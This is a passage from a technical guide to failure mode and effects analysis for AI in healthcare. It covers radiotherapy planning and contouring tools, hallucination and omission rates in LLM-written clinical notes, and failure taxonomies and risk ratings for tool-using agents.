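| Cause and failure mode | Events in the sequence |
| Effect | Hazardous situation and harm, as separate entries |
| Severity | Severity of the harm, on the file's own scale |
| Occurrence | Contribution to P1 |
| Detection | Reduction of P1 or P2, if somebody can act in time |
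| RPN | None |
| Recommended action | Risk control, with evidence that it is in place and that it works |

The team then adds what the FMEA does not cover, including normal use, foreseeable misuse and combinations of failures. It also has to judge all the remaining risks together, because several small ones can add up to a large one. Van Vroonhoven discourages estimating a device's risk without a control that is always part of the design. A "before" estimate for the head-scan tool with no radiologist would show a high risk, but nobody sells the tool for use that way.

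An assessor can learn a lot from a few checks:

- Follow the missed bleed from the hazard to the test report for each control. A gap means that the file does not meet the standard's requirement for traceability.
- Look for a hazardous situation in which nothing has failed. If there is none, the team has probably just copied its FMEA.
- Ask who estimated P2 and on what evidence. An engineer's guess is not enough for a figure that can change the result twentyfold.
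- Compare the date of the acceptance criteria with the date of the first test results.
- Ask for P1 by hospital, scanner and patient group, with the number of bleeds behind each figure.
- Find out how the hospitals sorted their scans before the tool arrived, and whether the doctors still mark urgent ones.

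## Worked examples: radiotherapy planning and medical imaging

Some of the fullest published FMEAs that include AI come from radiotherapy clinics and cover the whole workflow, in which the AI software is one step among many. To prepare a treatment, a physician outlines the tumour and nearby organs on a CT scan (contouring), and a planner chooses the beams and calculates the dose. The patient then usually receives the dose in many sessions, called fractions.

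Most of these analyses follow Task Group 100 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, which advises clinics to map the whole process before they rate O, S and D. On its scale, O rises from 1 for failures that occur less than 0.01% of the time to 10 for those that occur more than 5% of the time. D rises from 1 when 0.01% of failures go undetected to 10 when more than 20% do.

### Automated planning for cervical cancer

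The Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA) is a web tool from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. A clinic uploads a CT scan and a prescription, and the tool returns a finished plan for review. In *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (2019), Kisling, Johnson and colleagues analysed the version for cervical cancer. That version located the pelvic bones by matching the scan to previously outlined scans, an older technique than deep learning.

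Three physicists and a radiation oncologist divided the workflow into 30 steps. The physicists identified 68 failure modes with 113 causes, and six physicists at four centres in South Africa and Botswana checked that the list fitted their own clinics. The original three then agreed on ratings for each cause. They also estimated how far a set of extra checks would lower D. These are some of the highest-ranked rows:

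| Failure mode | Cause | O | S | D without and with extra checks | RPN without and with extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misplaces the isocentre, the point where the beams cross | Other markers on the scan, such as wires | 7 | 9 | 8 → 5 | 504 → 315 |
| Tool sets the metal jaws that shape the beam in an unsuitable position | Algorithm error | 10 | 7 | 6 → 4 | 420 → 280 |
| Physician does not review the plan thoroughly | Human error | 3 | 10 | 10 → 10 | 300 → 300 |
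| CT scan shows too small an area | Human error | 5 | 8 | 7 → 6 | 280 → 240 |
| Physician forgets to change the default prescription | Human error | 4 | 9 | 7 → 7 | 252 → 252 |

There were three kinds of extra checks: a second algorithm that repeats a step independently, a comparison with expected values, and guided questions for the staff. Kisling and colleagues assumed that a very effective check catches four-fifths of the errors that previously went undetected. For the jaws, that would lower the undetected share from 5% (D = 6) to 1% (D = 4), but would lower the RPN by only a third.

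With the checks, the average RPN fell from 91 to 68, and the number of rows at 200 or above fell from 15 to 7. Of the top ten rows, three concerned the automatic planning itself, down from six. These changes are forecasts, because nobody measured how many errors the checks catch.

Some of the occurrence (O) ratings have better support, because the team had run the tool on about 500 scans. Two failures in 500 gave O = 6. For failures that had never occurred, the team estimated O from experience and rated several algorithm errors 1. By the rule of three, 500 scans without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, which would be rated 7.

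The analysis led to additional automatic tests. Kisling and colleagues also recommended training users on the failure modes and keeping a full manual review of every plan.

### What later analyses of the same tool added

In *Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis to Evaluate Risk* (2022), Nealon, Balter and colleagues extended the analysis to the tool's whole workflow. They listed 290 failure modes, 126 of them specific to automation. According to *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, the largest group concerned editing, reviewing and uploading contours. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes how, in response, the team changed the software's interface, the checks and the user training.

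In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) looked for failure modes that both analyses had missed. Physicists, software developers and quality engineers, all with at least three years' experience of the RPA, each asked a language model of their choice to suggest some. The models produced 190 candidates. The team discarded 44 as vague or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new failure modes.

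How many of the 79 were useful depends on the test. Only three had an RPN above 125, the team's threshold for high risk:

| New failure mode | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User skips the quality checks, believing that the tool has done them | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |
| Each person assumes that somebody else is responsible | 8 | 4 | 8 | 256 |
| Clinic names nobody to check the contours | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 |

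Two groups of users in South Africa found these risks plausible but said their clinics already had safeguards, such as fixed duties for physicists and a final review by the oncologist. They also raised the practical concern of accidentally exporting the wrong plan. The new rows have not yet led to any tested change in the tool or the training.

The top row adds a new cause to an existing failure mode. Nealon and colleagues had already listed missing physics checks as a failure mode and attributed them to too much trust in automation. Nair and colleagues argue that unclear roles are a different cause. This cause still deserves its own row in a worksheet because its remedy is different.

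How much the language models contributed is also unclear, because no comparison group spent the same time searching without them. A fresh team might have found some of the 79 unaided.

### Predictions and a year of experience

At University Hospital Würzburg, a machine called Ethos adapts the treatment plan at each session. It scans the patient on the treatment couch, AI-based software proposes new contours, and the system calculates a new plan while the patient waits. The hospital's FMEA in 2022, before treatments began, identified 122 failure modes. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis after a year and 400 adaptive fractions.

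Staff had reported 126 irregularities in that year, 66 of them in adaptive treatments. A group of three oncologists, four physicists and two radiation therapists, with another physicist as moderator, went through the failure modes again. They merged some, added new ones from the reports and ended up with 111. Some of the ranks changed a lot:

| Failure | Rank in 2022 | Rank after a year |
|---|---|---|
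| A stand-in physician does not know the details of the patient's case | 7 | 1 |
| Staff do not enter a delivered fraction in the hospital's record system | Not listed | 2 |
| Staff cannot add up the new dose and the dose from earlier radiotherapy | 2 | 3 |
| Quality checks have limits too loose to reveal an error | 12 | 4 |
| Planner uses a wrong or outdated template | Below 20 | 5 |
| Large changes in the patient's anatomy upset the dose calculation | 4 | 16 |
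| Software outlines the tumour region wrongly | Below 20 | 19 |

Only seven of the new top 20 had been in the old top 20. Eleven had moved up from lower ranks, and two were new. Part of the change arose because the hospital had altered its rating scale. It had also introduced countermeasures in the meantime, such as limiting adaptive treatments to the pelvis, where large differences in density are less of a problem.

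Both new rows come from workflow steps that the hospital added after the first analysis. Ethos did not send the dose to the record system, so staff had to enter each fraction by hand. In non-adaptive treatments on the same machine, they failed to enter it at least 27 times. A clinic should therefore rate its countermeasures as new process steps with their own failure modes.

Other unexpected problems came from the software and could occur without an error by the AI. A tumour region that barely fitted into the treatment field at planning could be too long for it on the day of treatment. A few unintended clicks could also stop the software from recalculating certain contours.

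However, the most common adaptive irregularity was an inadequate software-generated outline of the tumour region. Staff reported it 24 times, or in about 6% of fractions if each report concerned a different fraction. It ranked only 19th, with an RPN of 43, because an oncologist checks and corrects the contours at the machine. The hospital now prefers to outline the tumour itself and let the software add the safety margin by a fixed formula.

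The reports are more useful for correcting the O column than the D column, because they contain only irregularities that somebody noticed. A wrong contour that passed every check is missing from them. To estimate D, the hospital would need a second, independent review of some contours that staff had already accepted.

Outside AI, a similar comparison in Erlangen found more gaps. Kornek (2023) counted 220 incident reports, of which only 77 contained a failure mode listed in the department's FMEA, which had taken 41 one-hour meetings. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024) then tested a reporting system linked to the FMEA, so that staff reports could supply error rates for the occurrence ratings.

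### FMEAs of automatic contouring

An FMEA of automatic contouring can leave out the contours themselves. In *Safety and efficiency of a fully automatic workflow for auto-segmentation in radiotherapy*, Cavus, Bulens and colleagues (2024) examined three commercial deep-learning programs at a Belgian hospital. In the manual workflow, staff had to send each scan to the program, choose the right model and save the result. The new workflow automated these steps.

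A team of nine, including physicists, radiation therapists and an oncologist, found 11 failure modes in the manual workflow and three in the automatic one. Automation removed the two failure modes with the highest RPNs, "wrong CT scan" (315) and "wrong set of contours" (280). But using the wrong scan protocol became more severe, because the automatic workflow picks the model from the scan's description and the error now leads to a model for the wrong part of the body. Its severity rose from 4 to 7, though its RPN rose only from 8 to 14.

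None of the rows covers a network that draws the bladder too small. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest a separate FMEA for each program. Their result therefore supports the claim that automation makes moving files safer, but not the claim that the contours are safe to use.

A team could start with the causes of failure in *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, which include poor image quality, unusual tumours, and how people defined the right answers in the training data. For occurrence ratings, *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm* studies how often one program fails badly in patients with head and neck cancer.

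### How much of an RPN of 240 comes from D

Mercolli and colleagues rate a simplified imaging workflow in which a model looks for tumours on a scan and physicians use its output to choose the treatment. They give three causes for a faulty output:

| Cause | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

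The ratings come from judgement. Mercolli and colleagues based the D of 10 less on evidence than on the assumption that the clinic knows nothing about the model's robustness and so has to expect the worst.

The order of the three causes hardly depends on that choice. Without D, the products are 24, 10 and 5. With D, the non-robust model stays first as long as its D is at least 2, which gives an RPN of 48. The size of the gap is less reliable. Mercolli and colleagues expect improper input to produce an output that people can recognise as faulty. But a scan from an unfamiliar machine might produce a plausible-looking output, and if D were therefore 10, the second row would have an RPN of 100.

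D matters more when the non-robust model is ranked against the rest of the worksheet. Three rows about interpreting the scan and choosing the treatment have an RPN of 120. The model's row ranks above them if its D is 6 or higher, ties with them at 5 and ranks below them at 4. One of the three lists "faulty AI output" as its cause, with O = 6, S = 10 and D = 2. The analysis therefore treats faulty outputs as almost undetectable in the model's own step but easy to detect when the physician reads the scan. If 2 is the right D for both steps, the model's row drops to fourth place.

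Both values can be correct if they describe detection at different points, but then they should not be ranked together. Mercolli and colleagues suggest lowering D in a second round if checks during interpretation stop faulty outputs from going further.

Mercolli and colleagues also describe the scale differently from the task group. They describe D = 10 as a failure that people detect in at most 20% of cases, whereas the task group assigns a 10 when more than 20% go undetected. If physicians caught 70% of the model's errors, D would be 10 on the task group's scale but lower under Mercolli and colleagues' description. For D to be 5 on the task group's scale, physicians could miss no more than about 2% of the errors.

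### Scores that differ between raters

De Kerf, Barragan-Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow*, asked eight European centres to rate the same imaginary workflow. Everything after the CT scan ran automatically until an oncologist and a physicist reviewed the finished plan. Some centres gave higher scores than others across the board, so the researchers divided each centre's ratings by its highest rating for O, S or D before multiplying them. For each step, they then averaged the highest risk score from each centre:

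| Step | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Manual review | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Automatic contouring | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Automatic planning | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| CT scan | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Assigning the patient to the workflow | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Software that runs the sequence | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The centres broadly agreed that the software running the sequence was the least worrying part. But manual review and contouring differed by only 0.02, which is tiny compared with the spread, so another eight centres could easily have ranked those two the other way round.

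Language models' ratings differed from experts' ratings even more. For the 79 new failure modes of the RPA, the models' ratings gave an average RPN of 110 and the experts' gave 36, mainly because the models rated S and D higher. The models and experts also ranked the failure modes differently. Nair and colleagues report a concordance index of 0.53, meaning that about 53% of pairs were in the same order in both rankings. They call this modest agreement, but a random ranking would average 50%.

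Multiplying the ratings magnifies small disagreements between raters. If one rater gives three 4s and another gives three 6s, the RPNs are 64 and 216, on opposite sides of the threshold of 125. Averaging the ratings before multiplying can also produce an RPN higher than any individual rater's. Suppose a physicist gives S = 9, O = 2 and D = 8, and an oncologist gives S = 9, O = 8 and D = 2. Both have an RPN of 144, but the average ratings give 9 × 5 × 5 = 225. Wegener and colleagues calculated their RPNs this way.

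A team should keep the individual ratings and discuss the rows where they differ most. In this example, the physicist may know how rarely the software fails, while the oncologist may know how easy the failure is to see. If each is right about that rating, O = 2 and D = 2 would give an RPN of just 36. *Evaluating Risk in Treating Prostate Cancer with Radiation* measures the agreement between five physicians with the intra-class correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between failure modes rather than from differences between raters.

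### Human review and the rank of AI errors

In these analyses, AI errors rank above workflow errors when the analysts expect nobody to catch them, and lower when they trust the reviewer:

| Study | Highest-ranked row or step | Rank of a wrong automatic contour, beam shape or finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mercolli and colleagues | Model is not robust | First of 12 |
| De Kerf and colleagues | Manual review | Second of six steps |
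| Kisling and colleagues, with extra checks | Tool misplaces the isocentre | Joint third of 113 |
| Nair and colleagues | User skips the quality checks | Fourth of 79 |
| Wegener and colleagues | Stand-in physician does not know the case | 19th of 111 |

De Kerf and colleagues conclude that the centres worry more about how people interact with the automation than about the automation itself. Their results are less clear-cut, because the centres also rated AI models that fail on unfamiliar patients as the riskiest cause. Harm requires both a wrong contour and a reviewer who misses it. The two rows therefore describe parts of the same accident, and ranking one above the other gives little guidance on where to start.

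The ratings for the RPA can show how errors by the tool combine with skipped physician reviews. Suppose the tool sets the jaws badly in 5% of plans, the lower limit for O = 10. With the extra checks, 1% of these errors go undetected (D = 4), so 1 patient in 2,000 has an undetected jaw error. The physician skips a thorough review in about 0.05% of cases (O = 3). If skipped reviews are independent of jaw errors, both occur for 1 patient in 40,000. A jaw error is therefore much more likely to get through because a review missed it than because the review was skipped, although the skipped review has the higher RPN. Skipped reviews also let through other errors, which this comparison leaves out.

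Telling staff to review carefully is a weak action unless the clinic also measures what they find. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) used the FMEA of the RPA to draw up a preliminary list of 90 review items and recruited eight physicists for a first test.

A clinic could also place known errors in test plans and count how many the reviewers find. The errors should be medium-sized because, as De Kerf and colleagues point out, large ones are obvious and small ones matter little. If the reviewers found 17 of 20, they would have missed 15%, which is D = 8 on the task group's scale. The 95% interval for that miss rate is 3% to 38%, and using the upper end to be cautious would give D = 10.

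## FMEA of language-model applications and agents

A reviewer checking an automatic contour knows which organ it should follow, but a language model summarising a hospital stay can misstate any fact in the record, in any sentence, or omit one without leaving a visible gap. FMEA still works for language-model applications, but four of their properties change how a team fills in the worksheet.

A language model's output is open-ended. A classifier for 43 road signs can mistake one sign for another in 1,806 ways, but nobody can list every wrong summary of a patient's record, and many different summaries would be right. A failure mode therefore has to describe how the text relates to its source, as in "summary names a diagnosis that is not in the record".

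The same prompt can produce different answers, because the model picks its words partly at random. Suppose a model leaves out a drug allergy in 2% of summaries. Comparing two runs reveals 98% of the omissions if every patient faces the same 2% risk, because the second run will nearly always mention the allergy. But the comparison reveals none of them if the model always leaves out the allergy for the same 2% of patients. Occurrence is the same in both cases, but the detection ratings are very different, so the team has to run each test prompt several times. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero and still warned readers not to assume that the answers would repeat.

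Another company often runs the model and can change it. Allaf and Ozcan requested GPT-4o by a dated version name, but DeepSeek-V3 only as "deepseek-chat". If a supplier puts a new model behind an undated name, the O and D ratings become outdated even though the team has changed nothing. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's directorate of health, reports the FDA's concern that device makers often know little about the design and training data of other companies' models. A team should pin the model version if it can, and otherwise rerun a set of test prompts every week.

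A language model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones, so readers can't tell them apart by style. Readers have to know the facts already or compare the text with its source.

### Hallucination and omission

Researchers usually sort errors in generated medical text into two failure modes, hallucinations (statements that the source does not support) and omissions (relevant facts in the source that the text leaves out). A reader can check a suspicious statement by looking it up, but has to go through the whole source to find an omission. The title of *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) indicates that automatic checkers have the same difficulty. The two failure modes therefore need separate detection ratings.

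Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted both kinds of error in notes that a language model had written from transcripts of doctor–patient consultations. They used the same 25 primary-care consultations in 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, which gave 450 notes. Two doctors checked each note sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment:

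| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |

Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major (44% compared with 17%), but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A team that tracks only hallucinations would therefore miss most of the major errors.

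The percentages are averages over 18 versions of the software, some of which the researchers rejected, so a team should use the results for the version it intends to run. Between Experiments 3 and 8, the researchers changed the prompt's template and style rules, and major omissions fell from 24 to 10. If the two prompts were equally good and omissions were independent, a difference this large would arise about 2% of the time. Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1, which could easily be due to chance.

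Adding a step does not always reduce errors. In Experiment 5, the model extracted facts from the transcript, then wrote the note from them, and made 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 in Experiment 3. By contrast, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports fewer hallucinations (20.6% against 33.6%) and fewer omissions in stroke treatment advice when several model roles share the work. The team has to measure the effect of an extra step before lowering a rating.

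In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari and colleagues say that they reduced major errors below the rates reported for human note-takers. An earlier study found an average of at least 1 error and 4 omissions in notes written by people, but it did not assess how those errors affected patient safety, so it gives no human rate for major errors. The paper was published by TORTUS, a supplier of note-writing software, which gives a hospital another reason to repeat the test on its own consultations.

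### Choosing the unit of analysis

The unit of analysis is whatever the team counts as one chance to fail, such as a sentence, a document, a task or a tool call. On the foundry's occurrence scale, the same major errors get very different ratings:

| Failure mode | Unit | Rate | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucination | Sentence in the note | 0.65% | 6 |
| Major hallucination | Note | Up to 19% | 10 |
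| Major omission | Sentence in the transcript | 0.58% | 6 |
| Major omission | Note | Up to 64% | 10 |

The figures per note are upper limits because some notes may contain several major errors. If half the notes with a major hallucination had two or more such errors, the share of affected notes would be lower but still far above the rate per sentence.

When errors are independent, a simple formula converts one unit into the other. If a fraction q of sentences are wrong and a document has n sentences, the share of documents with at least one error is

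P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 1.47% and 29 sentences, the average length of these notes, P is about 35%. A company could truthfully advertise 1.47% while a rival with an equally good product reported 35%. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. A team should check what each rate measures before comparing any two of them.

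A rate per sentence also falls if the model pads its notes. Adding 29 true but useless sentences to each note would halve the hallucination rate without removing any errors. The denominator of the omission rate includes greetings and small talk that don't belong in the note. If only 30% of the transcript sentences were relevant, the omission rate would be 11.5% instead of 3.45%.

The occurrence rating should be based on the unit that somebody acts on. For example, a doctor signs a whole note, so the rating should be per note. Smaller units are still useful for finding causes. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) notes that a single score at the end of a conversation can be a fair measure of overall quality but does not help developers find the mistake.

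Repeated errors can also inflate error counts. If the model invents a penicillin allergy and repeats it in three sections of a note, counting sentences gives three errors with one cause. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI note-writing products in use, found that repeats of the same finding across products and templates raise the count without adding independent evidence. It therefore lists those findings as failure modes but doesn't give rates for them.

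The choice of unit also affects how far a team can trust an automatic judge, usually a second language model that looks for errors. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), such a judge flagged 18 summaries of psychiatric records, and a human annotator confirmed at least one error in 13 of them. The judge was much less accurate at counting errors. It overcounted by an average of 4.3 per summary, and in one summary the annotator confirmed only 5 of the 100 errors it reported. The judge ranked summaries in roughly the right order, so a team could use it to decide which ones to read first, but not to fill in the occurrence (O) column.

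### An FMECA for discharge summaries

According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, only 1 of 30 studies in a review of medical summarisation had analysed the risks to patients. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) then adapted FMECA to analyse such risks in clinical text written by a language model. The review's lead author helped to develop this method.

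A panel of eight experts from different disciplines identified 14 failure modes from the literature and by brainstorming, and sorted them into categories. They rated occurrence, severity and detectability on five-point scales instead of ten-point ones. For the trial, GPT-OSS 120B wrote 36 discharge summaries from the records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals. The model is open, so a hospital can keep its own copy, which no supplier can change unnoticed.

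Reviewers annotated the summaries independently in two rounds. Their agreement improved between the rounds and reached "moderate-to-substantial" for identifying failure modes and "good" for rating severity and detectability. They gave the method an average score of 79.2 out of 100 on an adapted System Usability Scale, a standard ease-of-use questionnaire.

Good agreement between reviewers makes the ratings more useful, because two reviewers with different ideas of "severe" would produce different worksheets from the same text. But it doesn't show that the ratings are right, since both reviewers can overlook the same omission in a summary. Agreement can also improve because a panel gets used to working together, so another hospital should give its own reviewers a practice round.

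The trial is too small to support many occurrence ratings. If a failure mode did not appear in 36 independent summaries, its true rate could still be as high as 8%. But the summaries covered only four patients, so if a failure depends entirely on the patient's record, the trial has only four independent cases and the upper bound rises to 53%. A hospital estimating occurrence would therefore learn more from adding patients than from generating more summaries per patient.

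The rows below are invented, but they show how such a worksheet could look on five-point scales:

| Failure mode | Effect | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary omits that the hospital stopped a blood thinner | Family doctor renews it, and the patient bleeds | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Summary states an allergy that is not in the record | Patient gets a less suitable antibiotic | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
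| Summary gives the wrong date for an old operation | None in most cases | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The first row gets D = 5 because the family doctor sees only the summary. The hospital doctor who signs the summary has the record and knows the patient, so D might be 3 for that doctor. The worksheet should name the reader that the detection rating applies to.

With five-point scales, the RPN can't exceed 125. Task Group 100's threshold for closer attention in radiotherapy is also 125, so only a failure mode with the worst rating on all three scales would reach it. A team that adopts the five-point scales therefore needs a new threshold.

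Severity ratings will differ somewhat even with written rules. In *One note in three*, 25 of 32 severity grades matched exactly across two gradings, and the other seven differed by one level. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compared language models' grades with a clinician's on 20 facts. The grades matched on 14, but the clinician agreed with only three of the models' seven "critical" grades. A hospital that lets a model assign severity should have a clinician check at least the top grade.

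### Does the hallucination rate reflect the danger?

Allaf and Ozcan put 100 orthodontic questions to five language models and checked the 500 answers. They had planted something nonexistent, such as an invented bracket system, in 45 of the questions, so any detailed answer about it had to be wrong. They coded whole answers rather than individual claims.

Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination, but only 65 (13%) contained an error that could alter treatment. Most of the other hallucinated answers had problems with their references. Of the 449, 78 counted as hallucinated only because the automatic check of a reference had failed, which is a measurement error rather than a model error. If those 78 were not counted as hallucinated, the rate would be 74.2%.

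The five models' hallucination rates ranged from 73% to 100%, while their rates of clinically important errors ranged only from 10% to 16%. The spread in hallucination rates partly reflects how many references each model gives. Llama 3.3 gave 10.8 references per answer, of which 48.9% (5.3 per answer) were untraceable. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0, of which 15.8% (0.5 per answer) were untraceable. A hospital that chose a model by its overall hallucination rate would largely be selecting for reference quality.

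So the overall rate is a poor substitute for severity, at least on this test. Allaf and Ozcan set the severity levels themselves, and the overall rate was between 2.1 and 7.9 times the clinical rate, depending on which of their definitions they applied. The test is also a weak guide to ordinary use, because nearly half the questions contained a trap. Important errors occurred in 60 of 225 answers to those questions, but in only 5 of 275 answers to the rest. An occurrence rating would have to weight the two groups by how often real users ask about things that don't exist. Newer versions have since replaced the tested models.

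The results show that a second language model answering the same question is a much weaker control on the first than its own error rate suggests. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of clinically important errors, 10 in 100 questions, and Llama 3.3 had the highest, 16 in 100. They differed on only six questions, and Llama 3.3 failed on all six, so both models must have failed on the same 10 questions. If their failures were independent, they would share only 1.6 (0.10 × 0.16 × 100), or about four if all the failures fell on the 45 questions with a trap.

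No clinician acted on any of these answers, so the study can't show how often an important error would harm a patient. *Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework* proposes simulating how a model's error leads to harm and using the results in existing regulatory risk analyses. The results would still depend on assumptions about how clinicians respond.

### A language model as policy adviser

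In *Implementing Generative AI in Radiation Oncology*, Faught, Klages and colleagues at Ohio State University analysed a language model that would answer medical physicists' questions about departmental policies and professional guidelines. Six physicists each listed failure modes on their own and then rated the combined list. They found 22 failure modes, 14 of them with an RPN of at least 125 on the usual ten-point scales.

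The adviser's limited ability to handle policy updates was the only failure mode that appeared on all six lists. A worksheet entry would be clearer if it gave the failure mode as "adviser quotes a withdrawn version of the policy" and the cause as the outdated document collection. Detection needs particular care here because a physicist who has to ask about a rule may not know enough to notice a wrong answer.

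Half of the 22 failure modes came from just one physicist each. That suggests the list is incomplete, and a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed gives a rough idea of the gap. With 22 failure modes, 11 of them named once, and six people, the estimated total is

22 + 11 × (6 − 1) / 6 ≈ 31

So about nine more failure modes may be missing. The department then asked a language model to carry out its own FMEA, with 32 professional reports as background. The model listed ten failure modes, four of which were not on the physicists' list.

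For the six shared failure modes, the model's RPN and the physicists' were on the same side of 125, although they differed by up to 144 points. This agreement is limited evidence that the model rates risk as the physicists do, because it rated nine of its ten failure modes above 125. The four additions are useful suggestions, but the physicists should rate them before adding them to the worksheet.

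### Failure modes of agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps and uses tools, for example to search a database or make a payment. If each request to a tool (a tool call) has a 99% chance of being correct and a task needs 20 calls, at least one call goes wrong in 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% of tasks. The agent may notice and correct some of these errors, so the team should count failed tasks directly instead of estimating their number from failed calls.

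Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, collected 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. They sorted these into 65 types and also recorded who or what was responsible, the stage of the task and the ability involved. Some of the types are:

| Type | Research papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| External tool or service fails | 11 (2.8%) | 315 (26.3%) |
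| Agent misuses a tool | 11 (2.8%) | 178 (14.9%) |
| Agent runs unsafe code | 2 (0.5%) | 62 (5.2%) |
| Agent misinterprets what it perceives | 34 (8.6%) | 12 (1.0%) |
| Agent plans badly | 32 (8.1%) | 8 (0.7%) |

A team that read only the research papers would fill its worksheet with planning errors and could neglect broken connections to other software. The percentages are not occurrence rates, though, because nobody knows how many tasks ran without a failure. Li and colleagues also warn that the two sources may differ in what people notice and report. For example, GitHub issues may miss an agent that completes the wrong payment and announces success, because that failure is harder to notice and report than an error message from a tool.

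For FMEA, the most useful part of the taxonomy is that it separates failures with the same symptom by cause. If a tool call fails because the agent invented a wrong value, the agent is responsible. If the request was valid and the service was down, the cause is external. If the service returned a garbled reply and the agent used it without checking, both contributed. Each is a separate cause with its own control. Two human annotators agreed fairly well on responsibility for the GitHub records (a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

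Most of the 65 types belong in the cause column, as in the older catalogues. A team should sort the entries in Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy for AI agents the same way, and separately analyse failures that arise between agents.

### One row in full: a payment to the wrong account

Suppose a company's agent reads supplier invoices and pays them through a bank's payment tool. The team chooses a single payment as the unit of analysis because that is when money leaves the company. If the bank replies late and the agent repeats the request, the supplier may be paid twice. This failure needs its own row in the FMEA table.

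All figures in this example are invented. In a test with 3,000 old invoices and no real money, the agent chose the wrong account six times, always because it had copied the account number from an earlier invoice. The foundry's scales for occurrence and detection give the following ratings:

| Column | Before | After the action |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Pay each approved invoice to the supplier's confirmed account | Same |
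| Failure mode | Agent submits a payment to any other account | Same |
| Cause | Agent copies the number from an old invoice | Agent selects a supplier with a similar name |
| Effect | A stranger receives the money and the supplier remains unpaid | Wrong supplier receives the money and the right one remains unpaid |
| Severity | 8 | 8 |
| Prevention control | Prompt tells the agent to use the supplier database | Payment tool accepts only a supplier number and looks up the account itself |
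| Occurrence | 6 | 5 |
| Detection control | Bank compares the account holder's name with the supplier's | Software blocks payments that do not match the purchase order |
| Detection | 8 | 4 |
| RPN | 384 | 160 |

Six errors in 3,000 payments is 1 in 500, so O = 6. The bank's check would have caught four of the six errors. With so few cases, the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from 22% to 96%, and the lower end gives D = 8. If the agent makes ten tool calls per payment, the team could also count 6 errors in 30,000 calls, which would give O = 4 and cut the RPN to 256 without any change to the agent.

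The new payment tool removes the old cause, because the agent can no longer enter an account number. It also introduces a new cause, so the right-hand column should strictly be a separate row in the FMEA. The agent made no errors in a second test with 3,000 invoices, but by the rule of three its error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which gives O = 5. To rate detection, the team submitted 60 payments with the wrong supplier, and the software blocked 57. The 95% confidence interval for the share blocked extends down to 86%, so D = 4.

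An attacker might also send a forged invoice or plant a false supplier in the database, so these causes belong in the worksheet too.

### Triage by severity

An agent in use can generate far more warnings than people can read. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* therefore adapts severity levels from a military safety standard to decide who deals with each one:

- L1: the failure compromises the whole process, and automatic processing has to stop.
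- L2: the result is materially wrong, and a person has to review it before anyone relies on it.
- L3: the result is worse than it should be but usable, and people check samples.
- L4: the effect is negligible, and software handles it or it can wait.

The wrong payment would be L2. The full method multiplies severity by probability and exposure (how widely the failure spreads), but the experiment used only severity.

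The researchers ran an agent for checking company accounts 220 times on invented documents and planted one error in each of 100 sets. The monitors produced 10,453 findings. The triage sent 243 of these, about one in 43, to people for review and left the rest to automatic tracking.

That reduction does not show whether people received the right findings. Of the 243, 220 came from a quirk of the test software, which counted hidden files as missing documents. The monitors also reacted the same way with and without the planted errors, because the agent treated every document as an invoice and this fault hid everything else. The planted errors would therefore get a detection rating (D) of 10.

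The findings were not independent either, because two causes explain 98% of them. One monitor produced 10,057 findings, all caused by the wrong treatment of documents, and the hidden files accounted for another 220. The team should have one FMEA row for each cause instead of treating thousands of findings as separate failures. The experiment does support looking for such basic faults before testing whether an agent can detect subtle errors.

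### A formula for residual risk

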